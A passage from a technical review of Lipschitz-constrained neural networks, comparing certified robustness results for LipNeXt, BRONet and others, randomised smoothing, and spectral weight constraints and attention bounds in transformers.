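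Finally, the network pools each channel by taking the square root of the sum of the squared values at all positions, which is the length of the vector of those values. The lengths of two vectors differ by at most the distance between them, so this pooling is also 1-Lipschitz. If 64 positions all hold the value 1, the result is 8, whereas an average would give 1.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

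The table gives results without generated data, as percentages of test images, at the same three radii as before. Hu and colleagues took the figures for the older networks from Lai and colleagues, who had retrained LiResNet.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
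| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

LipNeXt is about the same size as BRONet, but its certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher at the smallest radius and 3.4 points higher at the largest. The AOL network still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.42, but its clean accuracy is 10 points lower than BRONet's. Losses that encourage large margins also trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy at larger radii.

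These radii are small. A perturbation of length 0.14 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each of the 3,072 values by 0.0025, less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The networks are also much less robust to the ℓ∞ perturbations common in adversarial training. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the large BRONet kept only 21.0% accuracy, compared with 73.71% for the best adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

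### Larger networks and generated data

Quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at radius 0.14 by 2 points, but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues write that enlarging the network further without extra data continued to raise clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. They attribute this to robust overfitting, but do not report results for those larger networks or certified accuracy on the training images.

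BRONet shows a similar pattern on CIFAR-100. Increasing n from one eighth of m to one half gives each block reflector four times as many parameters. In the wider of two networks that Lai and colleagues tested, this raised clean accuracy from 52.8% to 54.1% but lowered certified accuracy from 40.2% to 39.7% at radius 0.14 and from 20.3% to 18.6% at radius 0.42.

The experiments with generated data favour overfitting as the explanation, although a larger network trained with the same loss might instead settle at a different point on the trade-off between clean accuracy and margins. Adding generated data raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 0.14 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at radius 0.42. With this data, doubling the network to 512 million parameters improved all the results, giving 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% certified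 accuracy at the three radii.

Extra data also helped smaller networks more than extra size helped LipNeXt. Adding 4 million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 0.14 from 70.6% to 78.3%. A LipNeXt almost four times as large, trained without those images, reached 73.2%. A lack of parameters probably doesn't explain the difference, since the LipNeXt already exceeds the 154 million parameters that the law of robustness suggests for CIFAR-10.

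Generated images help much less than real ones, though. BRONet gained about 8 points from roughly 80 times as many training images. Fewer than two doublings of real data would have produced the same gain at the rate Prach and Lampert measured, 5 points per doubling. Some of BRONet's gain may also come from extra computation, because Lai and colleagues added three generated images to every real one, which made each training batch four times as large.

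### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, LipNeXt continued to improve with size without generated data. All figures below are for a radius of 0.14.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | None | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | None | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
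| LipNeXt | 1 billion | None | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | None | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves on earlier work by 3 points, but they compare it with BRONet trained without generated data. With generated data, BRONet comes within half a point of a LipNeXt more than 20 times as large, though LipNeXt is still well ahead in clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues report no ImageNet result for LipNeXt with generated data, so it is unclear how much of the benefit from each would remain if size and generated data were combined.

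Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a radius of 1. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet, but LipNeXt had about 40 times as many parameters. Training for the larger radius also lowered LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 16 points.

A more controlled test compared 32-layer networks of different widths on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% with about 64 million parameters to 30.0% with 1 billion. Each doubling of parameters added 1.6 to 2 points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less, and certified accuracy stopped rising at 64 layers.

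Despite its billion parameters, LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, each on a machine with eight H100 processors. LipNeXt can use fast 16-bit arithmetic, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need higher precision and LiResNet was unstable with 16-bit numbers.

LipNeXt appears to have the best published results for deterministic certificates at these radii as of October 2026, but Hu and colleagues measured these results themselves, and other groups need to confirm them. Such work takes a lot of compute. *LiST* (2026), a newer method for training Lipschitz-constrained networks, needed about 2,200 passes through CIFAR-10 and reports only one run of each experiment on larger datasets because of the compute required.

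### Comparison with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier without limiting its layers. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ and the next most common has p₂, the certified radius is

(σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

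Smoothing is a kind of Lipschitz control. Brau and colleagues explain that Ψ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, regardless of the original classifier. More noise therefore gives a smoother function but also makes the images harder to recognise.

The exact probabilities are unknown, so smoothing estimates them by running the classifier thousands or tens of thousands of times per image, while a 1-Lipschitz network needs only one run. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, smoothing a network of 20 million parameters with 10,000 noisy copies takes about 100 times as much computation as running the largest LipNeXt once. Hu and colleagues say that many smoothing studies test at most 1,000 images because smoothing takes so much computation.

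A smoothing certificate can also be wrong by chance. Researchers usually keep this probability below 0.1%, and reducing it further takes more noisy copies. Hu and colleagues consider even this risk unacceptable for security-critical uses. They chose radius 1 because it is common in work on smoothing, but they report no results for smoothed classifiers, so their paper doesn't show which approach certifies more images.

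A Lipschitz certificate has no such random error, but it is valid only if the software computes a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For example, stopping power iteration too early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also describe a formal check by Tobler and co-workers that found exploitable flaws in GloRo's published code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although most of them had adversarial examples within that distance.

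Networks designed to be 1-Lipschitz can have similar errors. Boissin and colleagues found that a published activation function lacked a scaling factor and had a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1. Ten such activations in a row could raise the bound to 32. Lai and colleagues found that LOT, a layer that approximates an orthogonal matrix step by step, was still not orthogonal after 50 steps from a common random starting point.

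Low-precision arithmetic may also introduce errors, a concern Brau and colleagues raise about LipNeXt. If rounding increased the norm of each of 64 weight matrices from 1 to 1.002, the product bound would rise to about 1.14, and certified radii that assumed a bound of 1 would be 14% too large.

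## Spectral constraints in transformers

LipNeXt scales to two billion parameters without attention, the central operation in transformers. Limiting the spectral norms of a transformer's weight matrices does not alone bound its Lipschitz constant, because attention multiplies parts of its input by one another. A bound also requires changing the attention or limiting the size of its inputs.

### Dot-product attention

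A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image. Each token is a vector, and three weight matrices map it to a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. For each token i, the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the values.

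*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. The reason is easiest to see when each token is a single number and all three weight matrices equal 1, so the score between two tokens is their product. If the tokens are 0, s and −s, the first token has a score of zero with every token, so its output is the plain average, 0.

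If we raise the first token from 0 to a small number t, its scores with the other two become ts and −ts, and attention weight shifts from −s to s. With s = 10 and t = 0.1, the output moves from 0 to about 5.8. With s = 100 and t = 0.01, it moves to about 58, so a tenth of the input change has ten times the effect. At t = 0, the output changes at a rate of 1/3 + 2s²/3, where the second term is the variance of the tokens. This rate grows without limit as s increases.

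Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Luo and colleagues point out that its slope grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. Software usually adds a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the slope finite, though it can still be very large.

### Attention with a finite Lipschitz constant

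The simplest remedy is to bound the inputs. As *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes, dot-product attention is locally Lipschitz. Luo and colleagues give a bound by Castin and co-workers for n tokens whose combined length is at most δ:

√3 × ‖W_V‖ × √(‖A‖² δ⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

W_V is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices with the factor 1/√d. If W_V and A both have norm 1 and there are 100 tokens, the bound is about 39 for δ = 1 and 3,470 for δ = 10.

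Pixel values have a fixed range, so attention in the first layer of an image model has a finite Lipschitz constant. But Kim and colleagues warn that a finite constant can still be too large to be useful. The range of inputs to each later layer depends on the weights of the layers before it. Passing those inputs through a squashing function would fix their range, but can make gradients vanish.

Kim and colleagues instead replaced the dot product with minus the squared distance between query and key. They also gave queries and keys the same weight matrix, so every token is at distance zero from itself and has its highest score with itself. A token at distance u has a weight of at most about e^(−u²), apart from scaling. This shrinks much faster than u² grows, so distant tokens can no longer make the output change arbitrarily fast. Without the shared matrix, they can, because a query may be far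 from its own key and equally far from two widely separated tokens.

The resulting bound does not depend on the size of the inputs, but it grows with sequence length. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises the Euclidean bound about fivefold and the ℓ∞ bound by about two thirds.

Kim and colleagues replaced dot products with distances in the attention layers of a character-level language model. This hardly changed the test loss. Sharing the matrix raised it slightly, and dividing each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound raised it further. With two layers and a fixed learning rate, the test loss was 1.061 for dot products, 1.168 for distances with a shared matrix and 1.246 with the division as well. Adding layers removed most of the difference. The best losses at any depth were 1.017, 1.008 and 1.029, in the same order. The dot-product model failed to train beyond ten layers.

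LipsFormer (Qi et al., 2023) scales each query, key and value to length 1. This scaling is unstable near zero, where a tiny change can reverse a vector's direction, so the denominator needs a small positive constant. Newhouse, Hess et al. noticed in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) that the official code sets this constant to zero, which may rule out any finite Lipschitz bound.

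Their own transformers divide the dot product of each query and key by d instead of √d, following Large and co-workers. If the entries of each query and key have a root mean square of at most 1, their dot product is at most d, so no score exceeds 1. The inputs must also stay small, which requires limits on the weights, because rescaling alone is not enough. In the example with single numbers, d is 1, so dividing by d changes nothing.

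### Seven weight constraints

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting a weight matrix during training. The table shows how applying each method once would change a matrix with singular values 3, 2 and 0.5. Methods that set a limit use 1, both kinds of decay are 10%, and the soft cap has strength α = 0.05.

| Method | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2.7, 1.8, 0.45 |
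| Spectral weight decay | 2.7, 2, 0.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.67, 0.17 |
| Projection to an orthogonal matrix | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spectral hammer | 1, 2, 0.5 |
| Spectral hard cap | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral soft cap | 1.87, 1.80, 0.50 |

Spectral weight decay is Yoshida and Miyato's method. The hammer resets only the largest singular value, so another can remain above the limit, as in the table. The two caps lower large values and leave small ones almost unchanged. Computing singular values at every update would be slow, so both caps use only matrix multiplications. The soft cap replaces each singular value x with y = x − αx³ and then replaces y with y + αy³.

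How well these constraints work depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. AdamW, a common choice, scales each entry of the update separately. If every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 update equals the learning rate η, the update's spectral norm is 1,000η. Muon, a newer optimiser, makes the update's singular values roughly equal and then multiplies by η, so the spectral norm is at most about η.

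With Muon, even ordinary weight decay strictly limits the norm of a weight matrix. If the decay parameter is λ and the learning rate is η, a matrix of norm w has a norm of at most w(1 − λη) + η after one update. At w = 1/λ, the decay exactly offsets the largest possible increase, so a matrix that starts below this norm can never exceed it. With λ = 0.1, for example, the limit is 10.

The same argument applies to the soft cap. Suppose the limit on singular values is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and there is no weight decay. An update can then raise a singular value from 1 to at most 1.1. With α = 0.159, the cap brings 1.1 back to 1 but lowers 0.5 only to 0.498. Newhouse and colleagues recalculate α whenever the learning rate changes and prove that a suitable value always exists. The hard cap, by contrast, has a fixed approximation error, which can build up late in training when the learning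 rate is close to zero.

They trained about 2,400 small networks. Two thirds were fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the rest were transformers trained on Shakespeare's works. Muon gave both a lower loss and a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. With Muon on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation and the two caps came within one percentage point of ordinary weight decay's accuracy and gave lower Lipschitz bounds. The hammer failed to keep the norms below their limit with Muon, which can raise many singular values at once.

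### From weight limits to a bound on the transformer

A standard transformer adds each block's output to its input, as residual networks do, so 24 blocks that are each 1-Lipschitz can raise the bound to 2²⁴, about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average instead,

(23/24) × input + (1/24) × block output,

which stays 1-Lipschitz if the block is. They also removed layer normalisation and divided the activation function by its steepest slope, 1.1289.

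They measure a token by the root mean square of its entries and a sequence by its largest token. They rescale the spectral norms to match, which makes no difference for square matrices. Their bound for attention is proportional to

max(1, ‖v‖ × max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where the norms are those of the values, queries and keys. To use it, they first calculate how large the numbers inside the network can become at each layer, then combine the layers' Lipschitz bounds.

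If every matrix has norm 1, the tokens do not grow and the bound stays small. If the norms can be as large as 16, a block of two matrices with an activation between them can multiply its input by up to 16 × 16/1.1289, or about 227. Averaging reduces this to about 10 per block. But when the tokens are ten times larger, the product in the attention bound is a hundred times larger, so the overall bound grows extremely fast with depth.

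### Accuracy at small and large bounds

A three-block transformer trained on Shakespeare's text, with a Lipschitz bound below 2, predicted 60% of held-out characters correctly. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline trained for longer with AdamW. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

Small bounds reduced accuracy much more for a transformer with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. The accuracy below is the percentage of held-out tokens that the model predicted correctly.

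| Model | Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 |
| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 |

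The constrained models needed four times as much training data and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ to match the baseline. However, they trained stably without layer normalisation, while the same architecture without weight limits diverged.

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful certificate. If the leading token's score were 10 above every other, the certified radius would be below 10⁻²⁶³, far smaller than any non-zero change that 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent. But the bound is only an upper limit, so it does not show that the model is fragile. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that it is very loose, because the model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. These activations are far below the worst case, but small values can still change quickly as the input changes. For example, sin(1,000,000x) never exceeds 1 but has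 a slope of a million at zero.

Even a small Lipschitz bound has limited meaning for text, since replacing a word usually changes the token's vector by a large amount. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and co-workers that measures changes to text by the number of edits, and certifies that the classifier's answer stays the same under up to a stated number of edits.

Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness to attacks only on fully connected CIFAR-10 networks. They compared two networks with about 45% clean accuracy. One was trained with Muon and the soft cap and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other was trained with AdamW and weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the Muon network kept higher accuracy under larger Euclidean perturbations. Because the two networks differ in both optimiser and constraint, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

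These bounds use root-mean-square norms, so they must be converted before they can be compared with those of 1-Lipschitz networks. For 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, multiplying them by √(10/3,072) gives Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. The constrained network is therefore slightly smoother than a 1-Lipschitz network has to be, but its clean accuracy is far below the 81.5% of a comparably certified LipNeXt. Part of that difference must come from the constrained network's size and architecture, because the unconstrained network was no more accurate.

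### Penalties in vision transformers

A penalty can make attention smoother near the data without a global guarantee. SpecFormer, for example, penalises large singular values in a vision transformer. Luo and colleagues cite a local bound by Hu and co-workers (2024) that supports this approach because it grows with the spectral norms of the query, key and value matrices. However, the bound is very loose. For 100 tokens of combined length at most 1 and spectral norms of 1, it is 20,200, while the formula of Castin and co-workers gives 39.

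JaSMin, a method that Yudin and co-workers proposed in 2025, penalises the sensitivity of the softmax weights instead. If p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest weights for a token, the penalty uses

g = p₁ × (1 − p₁ + p₂),

which is an upper bound on how strongly the weights react to changes in the scores. With two equal weights of 0.5, g is 0.5, the highest possible value. It is 0.01 when 100 tokens share the weight equally, and zero when one token has all of it. For each attention head, the method finds the token with the largest g and adds the logarithm of that value to the loss.

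A penalty that makes g small at the training inputs does not ensure that attention is smooth elsewhere. Attention may put almost all its weight on one token at one input and on another token at a nearby input, with a steep change between the two inputs.

Luo and colleagues regard constraining transformers for stability and robustness as an open problem. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. Kim and colleagues and Newhouse and colleagues measured held-out performance only on unmodified text, so the experiments above do not show whether Lipschitz limits help transformers generalise under attack.

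### Proposed directions

Newhouse and colleagues suggest that progress may require a different architecture or something better than a global bound. The 2026 reviews describe some of the tools. The local attention bounds that Luo and colleagues collect depend on the size of the input, so they avoid assuming the worst case at every layer. But certifying a prediction requires a local bound that holds throughout the ball around the input, and it also requires tracking the ball's image through every layer. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such bounds only for networks with one hidden layer.

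Besides penalties and specially constructed layers, Brau and colleagues present a third approach, which is to use optimisers that keep the weights within the constraint. Their main example is LipNeXt, whose certified accuracy on ImageNet is the best evidence for the approach. Muon with a spectral cap is less restrictive because it lets singular values fall below the limit instead of holding them all at 1. The language-model results show that this is practical for transformers, but they do not yet show that it gives useful certificates.

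Any such certificate also needs an upper bound on each norm. In the large transformers, Newhouse and colleagues estimated norms with two rounds of power iteration, and the true norms exceeded the limit by around 10%. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Each step multiplies the current matrix by its own transpose, and the estimate after k steps is the 2^k-th root of the result's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the estimates after zero, one and two steps are 7.071, 6.729 and 6.708, and none is below the true norm of √45.

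More training data may also help. Brau and colleagues consider generated images effective for Lipschitz networks but doubt that the benefits can continue indefinitely. Their evidence comes from image classifiers trained directly on the enlarged datasets, so it does not show whether pretraining a transformer on a large general dataset would reduce the performance lost by imposing a small Lipschitz bound.
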